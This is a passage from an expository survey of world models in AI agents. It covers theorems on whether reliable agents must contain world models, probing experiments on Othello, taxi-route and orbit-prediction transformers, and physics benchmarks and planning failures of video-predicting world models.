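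The bound limits only what the theorem guarantees, and a particular agent may know more about rare events, for instance because its developers added simulated accidents to the training data. Some goals would also expose an agent's ignorance of these events sooner. If the goal were to drop the mug, an agent whose policy treated drops as impossible might never lift it, and would then fail completely. But developers have little reason to give a robot goals like that.

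### A one-way inference

Both theorems show that if an agent is reliable across enough shifts or goals, its policy contains a model, so an agent without such a model cannot be reliable across all of them. An agent that has a model can also fail. It may plan badly with a good one, or a shortcut may override it, and one taxi-route model has a good map and still fails. Richens and Everitt's converse does not rule this out, because it shows only that someone could compute a good policy from an accurate causal model, not that an agent containing the model will do so.

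"Contains" is also a weaker claim here than it sounds. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, a giant table listing the right action for every goal and history, like the stored table of noughts-and-crosses positions, would satisfy the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover them all. However, the 2025 proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition. A table for just those goals would encode the transition probabilities but be of no direct use for anything else.

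The theorems cannot settle the dispute about how deployed systems organise what they have learned, because a large collection of heuristics that met the conditions would itself count as containing a model. They also give no reason to think that any deployed robot meets the conditions. They do make the weak form of the claim more plausible, since an imperfect agent must learn at least a model of common transitions, though it may omit rare ones. That is close to a partial model that works in ordinary conditions.

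### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2025 proof assumes a finite number of states, transition probabilities that never change, and an agent that sees the full state and never acts at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, because the proof relies on repeating the same transition many times. A shattered glass or a collision that wrecks the robot violates this last assumption. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover environments with irreversible accidents, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

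Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two halves of every either-or goal would have a failure rate of at most one half, and its choices would reveal nothing. The same paper shows that simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough, and that for deterministic agents the error then falls faster with depth. This doesn't help much with rare events. In one of the new goals, the agent chooses between getting an event on a single attempt and avoiding it on *m* attempts in a row. If the event has a probability of *P* = 0.001 on each attempt, a perfect agent chooses the second option until *m* reaches about 6,900, just as it would if the event were impossible.

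Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

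Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, explains why the original argument fails when an agent sees only part of its environment. Suppose a parked van may or may not be hiding a pedestrian. The chance that braking late will end in a collision is an average over the two cases. The agent's choices reveal only this average, and different hidden worlds can produce the same one. Nayebi proves instead that a capable agent needs something like a belief about what it cannot see. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions, and the agent's goals test that difference, its memory has to distinguish them. For example, a driverless car that saw someone walk behind the van must end up in a different internal state from one that saw nobody.

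Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a car whose tasks never involve hidden pedestrians doesn't need to remember them. Nayebi also requires the agent to do well on average rather than on every goal. This is more realistic, but it guarantees only that the agent's world model has a low average error across transitions, so the model could be badly wrong about a few of them.

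With perfectly recovered transition probabilities, we can predict the effects of an intervention, such as how likely a skid is if the car brakes now. But after an accident, investigators ask *counterfactual* questions, such as whether a car that braked and skidded would have stayed on the road if it had steered instead. Answering these generally requires further assumptions about how chance events would have turned out under the other action.

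Yamin and colleagues study agents that are not told which environment they are in. A warehouse floor might look the same whether it is dry or thinly coated in oil, but the safe speed differs. They prove that an agent that does well in both environments must reach such a spot with different memories in each. For example, it might remember its wheels slipping earlier on the oily floor. For a perfect agent, the two sets of possible memories cannot overlap at all.

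For an imperfect agent, the guarantee depends on how often the situation comes up. Suppose choosing the wrong speed loses at least 1 point and the agent's total loss is at most 0.1 points, ignoring any discount for later rewards. If good policies reach the spot in half of all runs, the distributions of memories in the two environments must differ by at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If they reach it in only a fifth of runs, the lower limit falls to zero, and the agent may treat the oily floor and the dry one as the same.

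## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

The theorems establish what a sufficiently reliable agent must have learned, but not what any particular network has learned. To find out, researchers can use a world small enough that they know its exact state at every moment. They generate sequences from it, such as the moves of a board game or the turns of a taxi ride, and train a network only to predict the next item, without showing it the board or the street map. They can then look for the true state in the network's activations, test its outputs in unusual situations, or train it further on a new task. These approaches have sometimes led to opposite conclusions about similar networks.

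### What counts as a learned world model

Li and colleagues also state their 2025 definition as an equation. Let *w* be the state of the world, φ(*w*) a simplified description of it, α(*w*) the data that the network receives about it, and *f* the network's calculation up to some internal layer. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that

*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

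In the robot vacuum cleaner example, *w* is the living room, α(*w*) is the camera image, and φ(*w*) is the robot's position on a floor plan. "Simple" often means linear, so *g* only computes weighted sums of activations. If *g* could be arbitrarily complicated, it might work out the position itself, and we would learn nothing about the network.

Three more conditions rule out uninteresting cases:

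- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can get the same description directly from the input. If the vacuum cleaner received its coordinates as input, finding them in its activations would be no surprise.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can get the description from the output either. A network trained to print its coordinates has to represent them.
- It is *causal* if the description determines some aspect of the output. Otherwise the network might contain a perfect floor plan that its later layers ignore.

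The first condition is easy to fail. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of some geographical facts, so a map of the world found in a language model's activations may already have been in the data.

Real networks meet such definitions only approximately. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a network could therefore combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they think many networks may do so.

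### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that had learned from lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. More than 99% of the moves it predicted were legal. The next question was whether the network kept track of the board, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains with a story. Suppose someone who can hear your game but not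 see it keeps calling out legal next moves, and you then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the game.

The 2023 team used probes to look for such a grid. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while slightly more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the linear probes had done poorly because of the choice of labels. Linear probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were wrong less than 1% of the time from the end of the fourth layer onwards. These labels suit the task better because the same rules apply to both players. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the network's predicted moves, which showed that the board representation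 affected its predictions.

Later work looked at how the network gets from the board to a legal move. Singh and colleagues tried to predict the activation of each neuron in the fifth layer from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these respond when a particular diagonal makes a move legal. The team then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. In a test that left out the centre of the board, the probability of the move that pattern made legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore behave roughly as described, but other parts of the network must contribute as well.

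*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers concluded from a 2024 analysis that the Othello network is a bag of heuristics rather than a coherent world model. The two descriptions overlap more than this suggests. A neuron that detects a legal diagonal implements part of the game's actual rules and will be right in any position, unlike a classifier that detects horses by a source tag. So showing that a network is brittle requires finding situations in which its rules give wrong answers, not just finding that it contains many narrow rules.

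### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) makes a similar claim about how language models do arithmetic. One neuron it classifies raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005". The paper labels this neuron with both a pattern of digits and a range of results from 4 to 6.

An invented example shows how such neurons could produce exact answers. For 47 + 38, one rule might favour results between 80 and 89, while another favours results ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. The last-digit rule holds for numbers of any size, but a range rule covers only the ranges the network has learned, so we should expect a network that relies on range rules to do worse on unusually large numbers.

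This is evidence about how 2024 models computed answers internally. It doesn't show that a system that writes out intermediate steps or calls a calculator has the same limits.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a much larger world in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training sequence gave the origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". They trained separate transformers on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing street lengths ("noisy" shortest paths), and random walks.

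All three networks had learned the city by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The network trained on shortest paths also found the shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places it had not seen in training.

Vafa and colleagues argued that predicting legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model, and illustrated this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and can use any column that is not full. A program that always gives every column the same probability predicts legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

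They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The *distinction* test takes two different situations and checks whether the network correctly identifies continuations that are legal in only one of them.

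They also tested how the networks coped with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves. They overrode 1% of the turns and left every street open, although press accounts often say that 1% of the streets were blocked.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no forced turns | 1% of turns forced | 10% forced | 75% forced |
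|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-path network's training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so if the test routes were similar in length, forcing 1% of turns would affect about a third of them. Success fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single forced turn usually ruined a route. This makes sense because a taxi on a shortest path never takes a wrong turn, so the network had no examples of recovering from one. Similarly, a policy that copies good drivers has few examples of returning from the edge of the road.

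Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The map for the random-walk network included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional errors.

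In Othello, performance also depended on the training data. A network trained on artificially generated games played almost perfectly even when moves were forced on it, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately. The two had scored about equally on the usual tests.

### A good map and a lost taxi

The random-walk network has a much better map than its routes suggested. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. They then located the taxi by finding the direction that best matched the network's current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right on at least 90% of visits in rides they had held back.

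The network also represents the streets. Eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, predicted where a legal turn would lead. They were right 89.2% of the time, even at intersections they had not been trained on.

To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for another intersection next to the goal. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network chose the move that would reach the goal from the new place. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of scenes when the edit used random intersections. This meets the causal condition in the definition above.

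A separate part of the activations indicates the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but on the longest trips the share of taxis that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. The ability to stay on real streets is therefore partly separate from the ability to reach the destination.

Although the network had such a map, it still produced impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these illegal moves to the way it stores positions. It must represent thousands of intersections with only 1,600 dimensions per layer, and most of the variation between intersections lies in just 244 of these. The directions that represent different intersections therefore overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a wrong intersection the best match, and the network may then choose a turn that exists at that intersection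 but not at the true one.

Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and its record of recent positions can correct the mistake. The serious errors occur mostly in long, wandering trips. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal produced 57% of the illegal moves, though they accounted for 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides.

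This may also explain the result of the earlier control experiment. Vafa and colleagues spread their artificial errors at random, but the network's errors cluster in particular situations and are often turns that would be legal elsewhere. The maps can therefore differ in quality even when the error rates are the same.

Beckmann and colleagues checked their explanation by repairing the activations just before an illegal move. Clearing the noise removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure. In another experiment, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every move:

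- On long trips without detours, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.
- With 75% of turns overridden by the network's least likely legal turn, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.
- The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

The repair removes about two thirds of the failures in the first result, but only about a quarter in the second. Losing track of the taxi is clearly an important cause, but most of the detour failures remain after the repair. Some of these may be slips that the added signal was too weak to prevent, and others may have different causes, such as stopping before the goal.

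Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression test measures. They kept pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17 as the destination got further away, even though the correct intersection could be read from the activations at the end of both routes in 99.8% of cases. The low scores therefore came mainly from errors in the long continuations, not from a failure to recognise that both routes ended at the same place.

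### Does the defence cover the shortest-path network?

Beckmann and colleagues defend the random-walk network, but the one that fell from 99% to 69% was the shortest-path network. When they ran the same tests on that network, only 12.7% of its intersections met the 90% standard, and street probes were right 23.5% of the time. They could read off the full set of legal turns for 18.1% of its intersections, compared with 99.4% for the random-walk network and 9.6% for always guessing the most common set.

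Despite these numbers, the shortest-path network does contain information about where the taxi is. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the right intersection 91% of the time. In a separate comparison, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe located the taxi in this network 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for their averaging method. But teleporting the taxi along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions. Neither method gives much evidence that the network uses the taxi's position as a point on a map.

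The two networks therefore fit different sides of the dispute about heuristics and world models. The random-walk network is close to the weak form of the claim, except that it fails by applying its map to the wrong place rather than by falling back on a rule of thumb. The shortest-path network fits the strong form better, because even a minor detour usually makes it fail.

The difference seems to come more from the content of the routes than from the amount of training or the size of the network. The shortest-path network was smaller and had far less data, but the noisy shortest-path network had the same design as the random-walk one and, counting repeated passes, trained on more symbols (about 8.4 billion, compared with 4.7 billion). Still, only 17.1% of its intersections met the standard. Random walks use every exit from each intersection, while efficient routes to a given destination use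 few of them, so a network can predict efficient routes well without learning where the other exits lead.

### Changing the training objective

Developers can also change what they train the network to predict. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next symbol. The network must predict that state from only its current state and the next symbol, which encourages it to summarise the whole route so far in its current state.

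On random walks, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85% to 95% when 75% of turns were replaced by random legal ones. Another method, predicting several symbols ahead, also reached 95%, but its compression score was 0.64. The ordinary network already scored higher on both measures than in the 2024 experiment. Teoh and colleagues had trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because they found that one was not enough.

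The gains are much smaller when the training data consist of shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a model to predict eight future symbols and to match its predicted internal states to the actual ones. With 1% of turns forced, the share of valid routes rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. A better training objective cannot easily make up for training routes that rarely use some streets.

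They also found that predicting several steps ahead can introduce errors. Suppose the training data contain two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training a small model to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the link from A to D, which neither route uses, because C and D both lead to E. Their additional requirement made such illegal shortcuts less likely but did not eliminate them.

### Testing what a network carries over to new tasks

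All the taxi tests concern navigation, the task the networks had learned. A world model should also help with new tasks. Someone who knows the streets of Manhattan can use that knowledge to choose a site for a fire station as well as to drive a taxi.

The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues turns this idea into a test called an *inductive bias probe*. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples are compatible with many rules. Unlike the probes described so far, this one does not look at activations. For a world with a finite number of states, such as the possible boards in Othello, it works as follows:

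1. Give every state a random label, either 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network further on a small number of sequences with these labels.
3. Record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time.

If two orders of moves lead to the same Othello board, a network that generalises on the basis of the board should give both the same label in every round. The first metric, R-IB, measures how consistently the predictions agree for sequences that lead to the same state. The second, D-IB, measures how often they differ for sequences that lead to different states. On both metrics, 1 is a perfect score and 0 means that the predictions are uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that labelled everything 0 would score 1 on R-IB despite scoring 0 on D-IB.

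The Othello transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves did not make the network more inclined to treat identical boards alike (R-IB), and the network became worse at telling different boards apart (D-IB).

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right, which was enough for its original task.

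This doesn't contradict the earlier probe results. The researchers trained different networks, and even within one network, a probe can extract information that the network wouldn't rely on when learning a new task. A network can also group by legal moves and still have a detailed model. The random-walk taxi network groups intersections this way and also represents nearly all of them individually.

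### Planetary orbits

The same paper applies the test to physics. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his laws also apply to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

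They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999). For the inductive bias probe, they replaced the random labels with 100 invented quantities, each a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network generalised poorly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

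They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

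The comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a network given only positions has little chance of working out that mass. This could explain errors in how the formulas depend on mass, but not why three of the five leave out distance, which the network could in principle compute from the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions made even this difficult. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which ones were close together, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the network's internal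 coordinates, it appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate representation of distances, the network could not calculate a force that depends on them.

Using fewer intervals makes their order easier to learn. In a simplified test with one coordinate, doubling the number of intervals made the network need about 2.2 times as much data to learn their order equally well. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, small errors built up from one prediction to the next, but adding noise to the training sequences made the network more robust to them.

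Liu and colleagues' last change was to limit how many past positions the network received. With a long record, it fitted an ellipse to the positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler might have done. When it received only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces instead. They chose this limit because, in Newton's mechanics, the last two positions determine the next one if the time steps are short. Both networks learned to predict the same orbits, but in Andreas's solar-system example, the first is closer to the orrery and the second to the gravitational simulator.

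## Experiments on models that predict video

The networks that predicted planetary orbits received each planet's coordinates. A robot's camera supplies only pixels, so a network that learns from video must also work out which objects are present, where they are and how fast they are moving. Robotics researchers train such networks to predict what happens next, and usually call the whole network a "world model". The name describes the network's purpose and doesn't show that it has learned any physical laws.

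### Pixels or representations

Video generators predict future images. Most current ones use *diffusion*, in which the network starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, leaving a clip that fits the opening frames. People can watch the clip and spot mistakes, but the network has to predict every visible detail, including ones irrelevant to the robot's task, such as fluttering leaves.

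In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an alternative called the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a predictor estimates the next latent state without generating the next image. The encoder can therefore leave out details such as the leaves. But an encoder that gave every image the same list would make prediction trivially easy, so training needs an extra constraint to prevent this. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), for example, requires the latent states to spread out evenly in all directions.

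Either design lets a robot try out actions in advance, as Craik imagined. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, describe the usual procedure for latent states. If *s* is the latent state, *a* the action and *P* the predictor, then

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *P*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Applying *P* repeatedly to a sequence of actions is called a *rollout*. In their experiments, planning works like this:

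1. Encode the current camera image and an image of the goal.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences and roll each one forward.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the best predicted results, and draw 300 new ones similar to them.
4. After 30 rounds, carry out the resulting sequence, then look again and make a new plan.

Each sequence has five predicted steps, so one plan takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. This takes a lot of compute if every prediction is an image. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives a planning time of about 4 minutes per action with generated pixels, compared with about 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions.

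### Simulated collisions

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested a hope still common at the time, that video generators would learn physical laws if they were large enough. They used simple two-dimensional scenes, such as a ball rolling at constant speed or two balls colliding. They trained diffusion models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Each model received three frames, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest of the video. A program then measured how fast the balls moved.

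For rolling balls within the training range, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012. The measuring program alone had an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were nearly perfect. When the ball's speed or size was outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Neither more videos nor larger models reliably reduced this error.

A model trained only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0) tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled a training example. The predictions improved as the gap between the two training ranges narrowed. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction mid-roll. Kang and colleagues call this *case-based* generalisation, because the model imitates the closest training example.

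They also tested which features the models use to match a new object to their training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape in this way. The models matched by colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last.

The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, which gives 70 combinations, and let them fall and collide. A large model trained on six combinations, which together included every pair of types, produced physically implausible videos for 67% of the new combinations. That rate fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 had a rate of 24%. The number of videos rose with the number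 of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but it fits the earlier finding that varied data help most.

The study used small models in toy worlds. A commercial generator is trained on so much video that few everyday scenes fall outside the range of its training data. The results are more worrying for rare events, where the closest training example may have a different outcome.

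### Predicting real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 real experiments for a test called Physics-IQ. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A model receives up to three seconds of video or a single frame, usually with a written description, and has to generate the next five seconds. The test compares the result with the real recording on four measures, including where and when things move.

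Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice. A score of 100% means the generated video is as close to the first recording as the second recording is. There is no human baseline because people cannot draw a video for comparison. In early 2025 the best model scored 29.5%. Models that produced more realistic-looking videos did not do better on physics, although some models got individual experiments right.

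Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that the test also measured other things. Of the 198 test clips, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The scoring also gave experiments uneven weight, because it pooled them all before dividing by the match between the two real recordings. As an invented example, suppose this match is 0.9 for a predictable experiment and 0.3 for a chaotic one, and a model achieves 0.3 on both. The model has done as well as anyone could expect on the chaotic experiment. Pooling gives it 0.6/1.2 = 50%, whereas scoring each experiment separately and averaging gives 67%.

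Rädsch and colleagues corrected these problems and ranked six newer models, including OpenAI's Sora 2, on both the original and corrected tests. The two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.46, equivalent to about 4 of the 15 pairs of models being in the opposite order. Small differences between models on the original test are therefore weak evidence about how well they capture physics.

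Other tests look for more specific weaknesses. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models do better on scenes that involve a single law, such as gravity or the conservation of momentum, than on scenes where the result of one law is the starting point for the next, as when a glass slides off a table and then hits the floor. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulated footage, although the same laws apply in both. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) varies the simulated physics to separate predictions based on the video a model is given from predictions based on learned habit.

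### Surprise at impossible events

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another. Researchers have adapted this idea for networks by treating prediction error as *surprise*. If a network has learned that objects are solid, its error should be larger when one passes through another.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind made from 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos, grouped in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible only when the obstacle is there, so a network cannot succeed by learning that one kind of ending is always wrong.

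On the main set, people judged 96.4% of the videos correctly (by majority vote among three viewers), while guessing would give 50%. Meta's V-JEPA 2 was the best model, with 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that answered questions about the videos, scored 55.6%, and Cosmos, a video generator, scored 49.4%. These models are from 2025. Bordes and colleagues mostly reported each model's best result from about a dozen runs, which overstates the models' typical accuracy.

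An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, which used much simpler scenes, but only 53.8% on the new one. The drop doesn't prove that it relied on a shortcut, because the new videos have moving cameras and hide objects for longer. A network that loses track of a hidden object will fail even if it has learned that objects are solid.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that linear probes on V-JEPA 2's internal representations could tell possible from impossible events about 58% of the time. Similar probes identified which of four appearances a scene had about 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Information about appearance is clearly much easier to extract, although the two tasks are not equally difficult.

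Surprise can also be misleading. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) notes that a high total error may come from another part of the scene, so it measures the error only where and when the violation is visible. Another check is to compare an impossible event with a harmless one. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its small JEPA model, also called LeWorldModel, showed more surprise when an object jumped to a new place than when nothing unusual happened. But *Two Actions from One State* (2026) finds that in one task, the jump caused only 1.3 times as much surprise as a change of colour. A related model that had learned to compare the results of different actions from the same starting point reached a ratio of 7.5. In two other tasks the ratio rose less, from 2.5 to 3.4 and from 1.9 to 3.0.

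High accuracy wouldn't settle the matter either. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) describes video models that match people's accuracy in physical reasoning but use different strategies.

### How planning fails

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026) reported that new papers from LeCun's circle showed current world models were still brittle. This matches the experiments by Maes and colleagues, which people have since associated with AMI Labs, LeCun's new company. LeCun is a co-author, but he lists New York University as his affiliation, and no author lists AMI Labs. The paper mainly presents software for training and testing world models, and includes the brittleness results as a case study.

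In the simulated Push-T task, a small pusher has to move a T-shaped block into place. The start and goal came from recordings of either an expert or random movements. Maes and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the random-movement setting. LeWorldModel and PLDM are JEPA models, while DINO-WM adds a predictor to an image encoder that other researchers had already trained.

| Planning success | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
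|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random recordings | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random, new pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Random, new pusher colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random, new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |

The drop between the first two rows is hard to interpret, because goals from random movements may be harder to reach. The last row is clearer, because the background colour has no effect on how a block moves, yet changing it cut LeWorldModel's success from about half to 6%. The model did much better with green backgrounds than with red or blue ones, probably because the target marker in the normal scene is green. Maes and colleagues suspect that it relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. PLDM still worked when the pusher's shape changed but failed when its colour changed, much as the video generators of 2024 gave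 more weight to colour than to shape.

They also found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) explains why a low error can be misleading. Developers usually measure this error one step ahead, on familiar sequences, and give the model the true state each time. A planner has to predict many steps ahead, using its own earlier predictions, for actions that may not be in the data.

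Planning can make this worse because it selects for errors. If the model accurately predicts the outcomes of 299 out of 300 action sequences but wrongly predicts that the other one leads straight to the goal, the planner will choose that one. Another model, TD-MPC2, succeeded only 12% of the time even on expert recordings, and Maes and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. Its planner proposed actions unlike those in the training data, and the predictor was wrong about them.

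### Faulty predictions on the road

The same problem would be more serious in a car. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, collected predictions from six video generators, five of which they tested on driving scenes and one on a robot arm. They sorted the faults into five types:

- poor visual quality, such as a truck with an odd shape
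- inconsistency over time, such as a blue car that suddenly appears from behind a truck
- broken traffic rules, such as a truck crossing while the signals contradict each other
- broken physics, such as traffic lights floating in the air
- failure to follow the instruction, such as a robot arm that moves the lid of a pot when the instruction was to take out the object inside

All six generators averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4. They scored lowest on consistency over time, from 1.8 to 2.2. A planner relying on such predictions might brake for a car that doesn't exist, or fail to brake for one that the generator has dropped. However, other AI models gave the scores, and Baraldi and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is more reliable. The generators also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the list of faults is more useful today than the scores.

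### The dispute over scale and architecture

OpenAI presented the first Sora as a step towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". As Motamed and colleagues summarise the argument for this view, predicting the next frame of a video requires knowing how objects move and that things fall, so a network trained on enough video should have to learn physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of Google's Veo 3, which can generate a video of a basketball bouncing down a flight of stairs with plausible gravity, momentum and deformation.

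LeCun disagrees with two parts of the current approach. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models. In his April lecture, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he asked why AI can win a mathematical olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. He also rejects predicting pixels, a position in the headline of Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, which reports on his talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026. A developer could agree with him about language models and still prefer a video generator to a JEPA.

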